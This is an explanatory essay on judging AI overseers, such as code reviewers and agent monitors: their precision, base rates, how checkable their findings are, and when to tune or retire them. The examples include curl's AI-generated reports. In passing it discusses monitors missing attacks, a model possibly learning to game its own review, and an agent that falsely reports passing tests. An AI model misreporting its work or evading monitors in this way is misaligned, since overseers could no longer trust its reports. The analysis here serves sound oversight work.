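# When to retire an AI overseer instead of improving it

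## What an AI overseer does and what its operator can choose

An AI overseer is an AI model that monitors or reviews the work of people or other AI systems and reports problems. Each report is called a finding. The organisation that runs the overseer is its operator. When an overseer performs badly, its operator can keep rewriting its instructions, make a more fundamental change, or switch it off.

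Two common types of AI overseer are the code reviewer and the agent monitor. Programmers usually submit a proposed change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues read before it joins the main code. An AI code reviewer reads the same edits and comments on the lines where it detects a fault. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software, all of which leaves a record. An agent monitor reads that record for signs that the agent did something it should not have done, such as deleting data nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents.

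Both types have spread because AI systems now produce more work than people can read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverted changes did not become more common, but many defects never lead to a revert. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in a larger body of code, human reviewers now leave roughly half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024.

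It is less clear that AI review reduces the workload of the remaining human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, 93% of whom had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Most said AI had made their own reviewing better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because people with more to review are more likely to use the tools. An operator whose reviewers are struggling to keep up cannot easily remove a poor overseer, because people would have to read everything again. But keeping it means that reviewers spend some of their limited attention on its false reports.

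### What follows a finding

Overseers differ in what their findings set in motion, and the same error can be trivial in one arrangement and expensive in another.

Some AI overseers only advise. According to Anthropic's documentation, the findings of its Code Review tool carry a severity label and neither approve nor block a pull request. A developer loses a little time seeing that a false alarm is wrong, but this adds up. One engineer interviewed by Newman and colleagues expected people to ignore their review bot because its first versions had been so noisy. A missed bug leaves the human reviewer no worse off than without the tool, provided they still review as carefully. That condition may not hold, since 46% of the developers who answered a question about this said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

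Other overseers send cases to a human, as many agent monitors do. Someone then has to open every case, so false alarms take up working hours. A miss is worse than in the advisory arrangement, because nobody reads the sessions that the monitor doesn't select.

An overseer can also block actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The agent receives each refusal with a reason and usually finds another route, so a false alarm leads to one retry. If it ended the session instead, it would be a serious nuisance in long tasks. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human.

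Some intermediate designs let the overseer stop work but let a human overrule it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Cloudflare's AI code reviewer can block a merge over a critical finding, but a human can force approval by commenting "break glass", according to the internet company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026).

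An operator can choose how much authority an overseer has, and can give it more authority over some matters than others. Cloudflare's AI code reviewer, for example, checks code against the company's written engineering standards. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the reviewer only makes recommendations when code breaches a newly approved standard. It withholds approval only after the company has separately promoted the standard to "enforced". Almost 16,000 of close to 230,000 findings, or about 7%, led the reviewer to withhold approval.

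An overseer's authority can also include permission to approve work. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot reviewer by default leaves comments that do not count towards the approvals a pull request needs. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let it approve changes, and to limit that power to chosen file paths (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This affects the harm from a missed bug more than the harm from a false alarm, because a reviewer that misses a bug can then supply one of the approvals the change needs, rather than just failing to flag it.

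### Counting the errors

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 10,000 sessions of work in a week, and in 10 of them an agent breaks a rule, say by using a password it had no permission to use. A monitor reads all the records. It reports 9 of the 10 violations, along with 100 sessions in which nothing was wrong.

| | Monitor reports it | Monitor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
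| No violation | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The 100 mistaken reports are false alarms, or findings of a problem where there was none. Precision is the share of an overseer's findings that are correct, here 9 of 109, or about 8%. Recall is the share of real problems that the overseer reports, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The base rate is the share of examined cases that have a real problem, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

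A fourth figure, the false positive rate, is easy to confuse with precision. It is the share of innocent cases that the overseer flags, here 100 of 9,990, or 1%. The monitor judges the other 99% correctly, yet about eleven in twelve of its findings are wrong because innocent sessions outnumber violations by 999 to 1. The 0.4% that Anthropic published for auto mode is a false positive rate, so calculating the classifier's precision also requires knowing how often agents attempt something dangerous.

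Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what each finding triggers. If a person needs 20 minutes to check one, the week's 109 findings take about 36 hours, about 33 of them spent on false alarms. If the monitor blocked sessions instead, it would stop 100 innocent ones. That would do little harm if the agent could try another route, but a good deal if it ended an overnight job.

### The operator's options

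Faced with such figures, an operator has six broad courses open.

- Tune it. Tuning means changing the overseer's prompt (its written instructions), its examples or its alarm threshold, while leaving its model and its access to information as they are. It is cheap and usually comes first. It also tends to trade one kind of error for another. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages that receive the same material. The first has an instruction to err towards blocking and answers at once; the second re-examines whatever the first flagged, under an instruction to reason carefully. With the first stage alone, Anthropic measured an 8.5% false positive rate and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. With both, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%, on a test set of only 52 real cases.
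- Change the model or what it can see. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. More information does not always help, however. In Anthropic's earlier tests the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's own messages and the output of its tools.
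- Narrow its scope. Cloudflare's first attempt, a simple prompt asking a model to find bugs, produced a flood of vague suggestions and invented syntax errors. Its present security reviewer has orders to report only what is "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and to leave theoretical risks alone. Operators often narrow scope through the prompt, so the line between this and tuning blurs. The difference is that narrowing changes which problems count as the overseer's job, and recall before and after is then no longer the same measurement.
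- Demote it, for instance from blocking to advising. An engineer in the study by Newman and colleagues had let a review agent post comments on its own until, in the engineer's words, "it went nuts" and colleagues complained. The engineer now runs it privately and sifts the findings before anyone else sees them. In the survey, 11% of those asked had scaled AI review back after negative feedback, or had seen others do so. Few ranked it as the most helpful remedy.
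- Suspend it. The operator stops relying on the findings for a while, with the decision still open. The overseer can keep running in shadow mode, which means that it records its findings and nobody acts on them. Someone still has to check a sample, or the pause yields no information.
- Retire it, which ends its use.

### The instrument and the task

Whether to retire an overseer is a separate question from whether its work should still be done, but people often confuse the two when they argue about switching one off. When an engineer proposes removing a noisy agent monitor, for example, someone may object that unwatched agents are dangerous. That is a good reason to watch agents, but not necessarily to use this monitor.

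An operator can give the overseer's task to another tool. Cloudflare's engineers complained about waiting minutes for the AI reviewer, so the company wrote some of its standards into linters, ordinary programs that check code against fixed rules. Reimann says these catch mechanical violations in milliseconds. Cloudflare kept the AI reviewer, but linters now check those rules too.

Claude Code's auto mode moved the approval of risky actions from users to a classifier model. Users had previously approved these actions one by one, and they accepted 97% of the requests. To test how closely people were reading, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in each session of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so developers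 at work may well do better than 13.6%. Even so, requiring human approval may provide very little actual oversight.

The same caution applies to retiring an AI overseer and having people take over. In the example of the 10,000 sessions, the staff who now spend 36 hours checking 109 findings could use that time to read 109 randomly chosen sessions instead. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would find a violation about once every nine weeks, whereas the monitor, despite its false alarms, leads them to nine a week. An operator who made this switch would still have people checking sessions, but they would miss nearly all the violations they now find. A cheaper or more accurate tool would change that comparison.

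A bad week is not enough evidence that further tuning is the wrong choice. Precision of 8% could come from a clumsy prompt, from a monitor that has no access to the permissions list and so cannot distinguish an allowed password from a forbidden one, or from violations so rare that even a very good overseer would raise mostly false alarms. Only the clumsy prompt is a reason to keep tuning, and the weekly figures look the same in all three cases.

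When tuning no longer improves an overseer, its operator still has to decide whether to keep it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The company tried changing the prompt and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It kept the classifier anyway, because auto mode was meant mainly for people who would otherwise have run the agent with no checks at all. For them, an overseer that misses 17% of dangerous actions was still a large improvement. Anthropic conceded that the same overseer is arguably worse for someone who carefully reads every request.

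## What makes a finding checkable

The error counts for the 10,000 agent sessions depend on knowing which sessions contained a violation. An operator normally learns this by checking findings one at a time, and some findings are much easier to check than others.

A finding can be plausible, correct, checkable or useful, and one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. It is plausible if a competent reader would take it seriously, and correct if the problem it describes is real. It is checkable if someone can find out with reasonable effort whether it is correct. It is useful if it leads to something worth doing.

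In May 2025 the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, received a report of a security flaw, with a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wasted far too much time on it. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. The report was plausible and checkable, but wrong. A finding can also be correct and easy to check but not worth anyone's time, such as a comment about a misspelt word in a throwaway script. A wrong finding can even be useful by accident, if it sends an engineer to a function where she notices a different bug.

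A plausible report used to be better evidence of a real flaw than it is now. Finding a flaw and writing it up took a person hours, which discouraged careless reports. A language model can produce a detailed, confident report in seconds, whether or not the flaw is real.

### Criteria

A checkable finding meets six conditions.

- It makes a specific claim. The reader can tell what the problem is, where it is, and which rule or expectation it breaks.
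- It points to evidence that exists. The file, log entry or quoted passage is where the finding places it.
- Someone else can reproduce it, by running the same test or by reading the same record and seeing the same thing.
- It is clear what would refute it.
- Someone can settle it without trusting the overseer. The model's confidence score doesn't count, and neither does its answer when someone asks whether it is sure.
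- Checking it costs less than it is worth.

Suppose a code reviewer reports that a bill-splitting function loses a cent when three people share ten dollars, and attaches a test that fails. This finding meets all six criteria. A developer can run the test in seconds, and a pass would refute the finding. The developer still has to judge whether the test expects the right answer, because a wrong test can fail on correct code.

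Suppose an agent monitor reports that an agent used a production password, and quotes the company's rule against this and the log entry that shows it. A reader can confirm in a minute or two that the quotations are genuine. Deciding whether the rule covers this case may take longer. The finding is wrong if the user gave permission, so the reader also needs access to the permission records. If the rule is vague, two careful readers may disagree even when they have all the evidence.

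The finding "This code looks risky" is hard to check because it doesn't specify what might go wrong. Nothing would refute it either, since the code could run for a year without trouble and still have been risky. An operator can check it only by reviewing the code from scratch, which is the work the overseer was meant to save. Operators can sometimes repair such a finding by requiring the overseer to name the circumstances in which the code fails. For example, someone can test the claim "It crashes when the list is empty."

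"This agent seems deceptive" has the same faults and a further one, since it concerns the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

### What a finding is worth

Whether a finding is worth checking depends partly on how often the overseer is right. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for this, which they used in designing OpenAI's code reviewer. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S what a correct finding saves, K the effort of checking it, and F the damage a false alarm does beyond that effort. F might include a developer breaking working code or paying less attention to the next finding.

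Somebody has to check every finding, so the operator always pays K. With probability p the finding is correct and the operator gains S. With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the operator loses F. The expected value of a finding is therefore:

V = pS − K − (1 − p)F

Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the break-even precision, which is the lowest precision at which findings pay for themselves:

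p = (K + F) / (S + F)

The table applies this to four kinds of code review comment. The costs are in minutes and purely illustrative.

| Finding | K | S | F | Break-even precision | Value at 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug with a failing test | 5 | 120 | 5 | 8% | +52.5 |
| Same bug, described in words | 30 | 120 | 5 | 28% | +27.5 |
| "This code looks risky" | 90 | 120 | 5 | 76% | −32.5 |
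| Remark about style | 5 | 2 | 5 | none | −6.5 |

The first three rows differ only in how much work it takes to check a finding, yet the precision that the overseer needs rises from 8% to 76%. An overseer that is right 40% of the time would be worth running if it attached tests, but not if it only called code risky. So an operator can sometimes make an inaccurate overseer useful by having it supply better evidence, even if it is right no more often than before.

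The remark about style is never worth making, because checking it takes more time than it saves. Even if it were certain to be correct, the developer would lose three minutes. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about flagging a typo in a personal research notebook.

The formula also applies to the agent monitor with 9 correct findings out of 109. If each check takes 20 minutes and false alarms do no other harm, the monitor breaks even when catching a violation is worth about four hours of work. If the monitor also blocks sessions, and each mistaken block wastes an hour, the break-even value rises to about 15 hours.

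S is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Finding a bug that the ordinary tests would have caught the next morning saves very little, while finding one that would have exposed customers' data could save a great deal. Anyone who wants to keep a bad overseer can therefore justify it by imagining a large enough disaster. The formula also leaves out problems the overseer misses, and it assumes that whoever checks a finding reaches the right answer.

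### How often people act on findings

Operators seldom know the precision of an overseer in daily use, because nobody has labelled its findings as correct or incorrect. They can more easily count how often recipients act on them. An effective false positive is a finding after which the recipient took no useful action, whether or not it was correct. A correct finding that is ignored counts as a failure because it took up someone's attention and changed nothing. Google has held code-checking tools to a limit of 10% effective false positives.

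AI code reviewers are far from 10%. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. The rate was 53% for comments on changes written by people and 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments by three AI tools on pull requests in 341 open-source Python projects. Someone had marked the discussion as resolved under 72.9% of comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% from the coding tool Cursor and 54.8% from Codex. Discussions were marked as resolved more often when the comment included a ready-made edit that the developer could apply (75.5%) than when it didn't (64.6%).

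The researchers also looked at why comments went unresolved, using 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was intentional. In 67 the suggestion was incorrect, and in another 12 the tool had overlooked a fix that was already there. In 114 the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. Others put the work off, passed it to someone else or accepted the flaw as a trade-off. Clear mistakes by the tool thus account for about a sixth of the discussions, or a quarter if we include the 39 in which a developer questioned or disputed the comment. But 14,596 of the 15,652 unresolved comments drew no reply, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

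Older tools did much worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI review tools on GitHub, most of them built on OpenAI's models. Four had enough usable comments to measure their effect. The researchers used language models to judge whether later edits did what each comment suggested, after testing the method on 150 human-labelled comments. Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to a change, compared with 60% of human reviewers' comments in the same projects. The two tools that commented on particular blocks of code did better than the two that commented on whole files.

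About a quarter of the comments from the most popular tool were too general to assess, such as a suggestion to test thoroughly. Nobody can tell whether advice like this was right, or even whether the developer followed it.

Readers can't use the three studies to rank tools, because each measured something different. OpenAI counted code changes by the author, Cynthia and colleagues counted resolved discussions, and Sun and colleagues compared comments with later edits.

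None of these rates measures precision, either, because people act on some findings that are wrong. A developer may make a pointless change because it is quicker than arguing, particularly if the reviewer can withhold approval. A developer who passes the comment to a coding agent may never judge it. In the data from Cynthia and colleagues, an AI agent rather than a person had resolved 1,627 of the discussions. People also fail to act on correct findings because they have no time, the flaw doesn't matter to them, or they plan to fix it later.

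A rising action rate may therefore mean that the overseer has become more accurate, or that it has moved to trivial suggestions that are easy to accept. Cynthia and colleagues found the highest rate, 83.7%, among comments that gave no explanation, and 89% of those comments concerned surface matters such as documentation and naming. To estimate precision, an operator needs people to judge a sample of findings on their merits, including those that everybody ignored.

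### Two kinds of report at curl

curl's maintainers have dealt with AI-generated findings of very different quality, and Stenberg has published figures throughout. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, but the reports were getting worse. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were "AI slop". Each report occupied three or four people for anything from half an hour to three hours. Even at the bottom of that range, the team spent 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability. Some of its members had only about three hours a week for curl.

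A few weeks later a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the project a list of more than two hundred possible flaws, most of which he had found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, reports that the list led to about 50 fixes. His examples name a function or a place in the code and explain the fault. One concerned a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The bug had been there for over a decade. The finding quoted the line where the function could exit early and gave the number of the later line that should have released the memory. A maintainer could confirm it by reading about ten lines of code.

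By mid-October 2025 the maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and a similar tool made by the security company Aisle. They confirmed and fixed about 15%, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 17 October 2025. If the other 85% count as effective false positives, these tools did far worse than OpenAI's code reviewer, yet Stenberg was delighted with them. Few of the findings were complete nonsense, and two maintainers did most of the work on the first list in a couple of days, which suggests that each finding took minutes rather than hours to check. The comparison with the paid reports is imperfect because those all alleged security flaws, which take more people to assess than ordinary bugs. Still, the difference in checking time is large enough to explain much of the difference in how maintainers received them.

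curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports describing a confirmed vulnerability had recovered to 15–16%. It is hard to say how much of this was due to ending the rewards and how much to better AI tools. A few days after the rewards ended, Stenberg had said that the change might not make much difference.

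Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. They arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg noted in slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. A maintainer who thinks to check for a fabricated function name can expose it quickly, but can need days to work out whether a real bug endangers users. By October 2026 curl was receiving about ten reports a day, and on 26 October it began asking people to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Serious flaws stay private until there is a fix.

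curl's current disclosure policy still offers no reward. It asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. It also lists things that the project does not consider vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and transfers that never end. The list makes future findings more checkable, because it settles in advance part of what "vulnerability" means.

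That definition mattered in November, when Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that examines open-source code for security flaws, sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities, each with instructions for triggering it. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and 3 were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

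The scanner's precision was therefore 91% for the claim "there is a fault here" and 11% for the claim "there is a vulnerability here". curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. Human reporters also misjudge severity, as Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop*, but he adds that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. An overseer can nearly always be right that a fault exists, supply good evidence, and still not be worth its operator's time.

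An empty report is harder to check than any of these. When an overseer reports nothing, a reader has no line of code to look up and can only search again by some other means. For example, in August 2026 Stenberg said that AI security tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026), who works for Aisle and has a product to promote, reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's system found six vulnerabilities there within days.

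### Claims about intent

A curl maintainer can usually settle a dispute by running the code. There may be no such test when a monitor flags an agent as deceptive, because that finding is about why the agent did something.

Suppose an agent tells its user that all the tests passed, but the log shows that two failed. Anyone can confirm from the log that the statement was false. The record will usually also show whether the agent had received the failing results before it made the statement, but it may not show whether the agent meant to mislead. The agent might have misread the output, summarised an earlier run, or learned in training to end every task by reporting success. Its own explanation is not independent evidence, and a second model reading the same transcript has no better access to the agent's intent. It may not even be clear what would make it true that the agent meant to mislead,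 since people disagree about whether such systems have intentions.

Operators can get some indirect evidence by restarting the agent many times from the same point and changing one thing, such as telling it that a script will verify the test results. If the false reports then disappear, that suggests they depended on the agent expecting no check. This is evidence about the agent's tendencies, but it cannot establish what happened in the original session. Operators can also plant known problems to see whether the overseer reports them. For example, they could instruct a model to deceive its user and count how often the monitor notices. But instructed deception may look quite different from deception that arises on its own, so a monitor that scores well on this test might still miss the latter.

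OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with its code reviewer, because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was learning to game its own checks. They acknowledged that there is "no clean direct measurement of this" and instead compared how often people acted on the reviewer's comments, which was 46% for AI-written code and 53% for human-written code. They concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective. These rates are weak evidence for that, because they cover only the comments that the reviewer made. If the model had learned not to flag certain faults in its own code, both rates could stay the same.

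The best remedy is often to have the overseer report what happened and let a human judge the motive. "The agent said that all tests passed, but the log shows two failures" is a checkable finding. It leaves out the motive, which matters because an agent that misreads logs needs a different correction from one that hides bad news. But a person can start investigating from it.

### Findings that stay uncheckable

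Sometimes the operator asks for evidence and the overseer supplies none, cites passages that don't exist, or keeps returning to impressions that nobody can confirm. There is then a strong argument for retiring it. If nobody can tell which findings are correct, nobody can estimate the overseer's precision, p, which the operator needs to calculate the value of a finding. Reading the findings takes time whether or not they are correct. A new prompt may produce fewer findings or more persuasive ones, but the operator can't tell whether they are better. It is just as hard to show that the prompt has failed, so no result will ever give the operator a reason to stop trying to improve the overseer.

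The main reply is that a finding can direct attention without proving anything. A monitor may be vague or mistaken about what happened in a session and still pick out sessions worth reading. This reply is good when the monitor does pick out such sessions, and an operator can test whether it does. If the monitor in the earlier example had flagged its 109 sessions with only "this looks suspicious", it would still have led staff to the same 9 violations. Staff couldn't have checked the individual findings, but they could still have shown that the monitor's choice of sessions was about 80 times better than chance.

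To test the monitor fairly, the operator should mix flagged sessions with randomly chosen ones and not tell the readers which are which. Readers who expect trouble look harder and are more likely to treat doubtful cases as violations. Passing the test would justify using the monitor to decide what people read first, but not letting it block work or accuse anyone, as some universities did when they held misconduct hearings based only on an AI-writing detector.

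The same test works for a monitor that reports deception, as long as readers can check for something specific. If the flagged sessions contain many more false statements than the random ones, the monitor is a useful detector of false statements, and the operator can measure and improve it as one. If a large enough sample of flagged sessions contains no more false statements, broken rules or other confirmable problems than the random sessions, the monitor may still be detecting deception that leaves no trace, but nobody can rule that out or act on it. Reading sessions at random would find just as many confirmable problems and would also let the operator estimate the base rate.

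## Whether a better prompt could make the overseer accurate enough

An operator who can check findings can measure the monitor's precision, and when it is low, someone usually rewrites the prompt. Suppose the company with 10,000 agent sessions a week wants half of its monitor's findings to be correct, up from 8%, and still wants to catch 9 violations in 10. False alarms must then fall from 100 a week to 9. The new prompt has to make the monitor better at telling violations from innocent sessions, because a monitor that simply reports less of everything will also miss more violations.

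### Thresholds and discrimination

The monitor might give each session a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and report those that score above 80, its alarm threshold. Violations tend to score higher than innocent sessions, but the two groups overlap. Raising the threshold to 90 removes some false alarms but misses violations that score between 80 and 90. Lowering it catches more violations but adds false alarms. Neither change affects the scores, so neither improves the monitor's discrimination, its ability to tell the two groups apart.

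Many AI overseers give no score and either report a problem or report nothing, but their prompts still set a threshold for reporting. An instruction such as "Report only what you are certain of" raises that threshold, while "report anything unusual" lowers it.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. An overseer that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, because if it reports 30% of all sessions, it will catch 30% of the violations and flag 30% of the innocent ones. A better overseer's curve bends towards the top left corner, where recall is high and false alarms are few. Changing the threshold moves the overseer to a different point on the same curve, so raising the whole curve requires the overseer to get better at telling violations from innocent sessions.

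The table shows one such curve for the agent monitor. It assumes that the scores of violations and of innocent sessions form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the earlier 9 correct findings and 100 false alarms. The last two columns show the value of the violations caught minus 20 minutes of checking per finding.

| False alarms a week | Violations caught, of 10 | Precision | Net hours gained if a catch is worth 4 hours | Net hours gained if a catch is worth 100 hours |
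|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.8 | 2% | −131 | +805 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8% | 0 | +864 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 15% | +14 | +830 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 41% | +22 | +692 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 50% | +22 | +649 |

A stricter threshold alone can bring precision to 50%, but the monitor then catches 6.5 violations a week instead of 9. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does. If catching a violation is worth 4 hours of work, the monitor breaks even at its present threshold and becomes worth running at a stricter one. If catching a violation is worth 100 hours, the same change loses about 215 hours a week. Real scores seldom form bell curves, so an operator would need to plot its own, but adjusting the threshold takes so little effort that operators should try it before considering retirement.

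### How much better it would have to be

The likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change anyone's mind. It is the overseer's recall divided by its false positive rate, or how many times more likely the overseer is to flag a session with a violation than an innocent one. For the monitor, the ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90.

Before the monitor has read a session, the odds that it contains a violation are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A finding multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 90, which makes them about 1 to 11, the same 8% precision as before. Reaching 50% precision requires even odds, so the likelihood ratio has to rise to 999. With recall held at 90%, the false positive rate must then fall from 1% to 0.09%. Recall is held fixed because a stricter threshold also raises the ratio, without improving discrimination. At the threshold that gives 10 false alarms a week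 in the table above, the ratio is already about 700.

For any target precision P and base rate b:

likelihood ratio needed = P / (1 − P) × (1 − b) / b

The next table applies this to a target of 50%. Its last column gives the precision of the current monitor, which has a ratio of 90, at each base rate.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | False alarms allowed per 10,000 innocent sessions, at 90% recall | Precision of the present monitor |
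|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 91 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.9 | 0.9% |

The same monitor would be excellent if one session in ten contained a violation and nearly useless if one in ten thousand did. An operator can therefore sometimes reach its target without improving the monitor, by running it only on sessions where violations are common, such as those in which an agent accessed customers' data. The monitor will then miss any violations in the other sessions.

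The target of 50% precision is also arbitrary. If each check takes 20 minutes and false alarms do no other harm, the value formula for findings gives a break-even precision of 50% when catching a violation is worth 40 minutes, 8% when it is worth 4 hours, and 0.8% when it is worth 40 hours. Reaching those precisions requires likelihood ratios of 999, 91 and 8. An overseer that looks for disastrous violations can therefore be far less discriminating than one that looks for minor ones, as long as somebody has time to read its reports.

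### What prompts have improved

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tested code reviewers with guidelines that ranged from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. Stricter guidelines raised precision but lowered recall. By contrast, GPT-5 both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code, instead of seeing only the edits. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

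Suppose an edit renames a function. A reviewer that sees only the edit cannot tell whether another file still uses the old name. It can warn every time and usually be wrong, or stay silent and miss the occasional breakage. The prompt can only determine which of these it does, but a search of the repository would show whether the old name is still in use.

But the guidelines in this comparison told the models how much to report. A prompt can also tell a model how to investigate, and some evidence suggests that this improves discrimination. In Claude Code's auto mode, adding the classifier's second stage, which rereads the same material more carefully, cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. If the scores followed bell curves like those in the first table, raising the first stage's threshold for flagging enough to reach 0.4% false positives would have raised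 its misses to about 41%, so the second stage probably discriminates better. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the assumed curves and the miss rates come from only 52 real cases. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra reasoning time. Trębacz and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget mostly improved their reviewer's calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) and reduced false alarms.

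Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is another favourable case. In this experiment, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. Claudius at first quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with research tools before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes it made. Better prompts also reduced its unwise discounts. But Claudius was a shopkeeper, not an overseer, and it had received newer models and better tools at about the same time. Its customers, Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for bargains.

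A better prompt can help when a model has the ability and the evidence to get a case right but skips a step. It can also supply a missing fact, such as which passwords agents may use. An operator should try such changes before deciding that no prompt will work. Prompt optimisers make the search easier by automatically generating and scoring many wordings. However, the best of several hundred wordings will look better than it is, so the operator needs to confirm any gain on labelled cases that played no part in the search.

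To tell a real gain from a shift in threshold, the operator can run the monitor with the old and new prompts on the same labelled sessions, set each threshold so that the monitor catches 9 in 10 of the known violations, and compare the number of false alarms. If the counts are about equal, the new prompt has only moved the threshold. A week's data is too little for this, because a monitor that catches 9 of 10 known violations could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 caught out of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. Few operators have 100 real violations on file, so most would have to add planted ones.

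If several quite different prompts give about the same number of false alarms at the same recall, something other than the wording is probably limiting the overseer's accuracy.

### Missing information

Suppose 60 of the 100 weekly false alarms occur because the monitor can't see the permissions list and flags sessions that used a permitted password. In the record it reads, these sessions look exactly like those that used a forbidden password, so any prompt that stops the 60 false alarms will also stop the monitor from flagging the real violations.

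An operator can test whether the overseer lacks necessary information by giving competent people exactly what it received for a mixture of correct findings and false alarms, without telling them which are which. If they can't separate the two either, the material is probably inadequate. The operator can then add whatever seems to be missing and run the overseer again, as OpenAI did when it tried GPT-5 with and without the repository. The rerun is necessary because extra material can also distract a model. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier did worse when it could see the agent's own messages. If people succeed with the original material and the overseer fails, the necessary information was there, and a clearer procedure or a stronger model may be enough.

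Sometimes the overseer doesn't know what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an automated check on code during a model's training can draw on extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use has to work from incomplete specifications and avoid assuming too much about what the developer wanted. A reviewer that did well in laboratory tests may therefore raise false alarms in daily use until developers write down what their changes are for.

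### Labels that experts dispute

Tuning a prompt requires labelled cases to score the overseer against. When violations are rare, even a few wrong labels can make the score useless. Suppose the people who label the 10,000 sessions recognise all 10 violations but also mislabel one innocent session in a thousand. They will record 20 violations, half of them wrongly. A perfect overseer would report only the 10 real ones and appear to have a recall of 50%. An operator who rewrote the prompt to improve that score would teach the overseer to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

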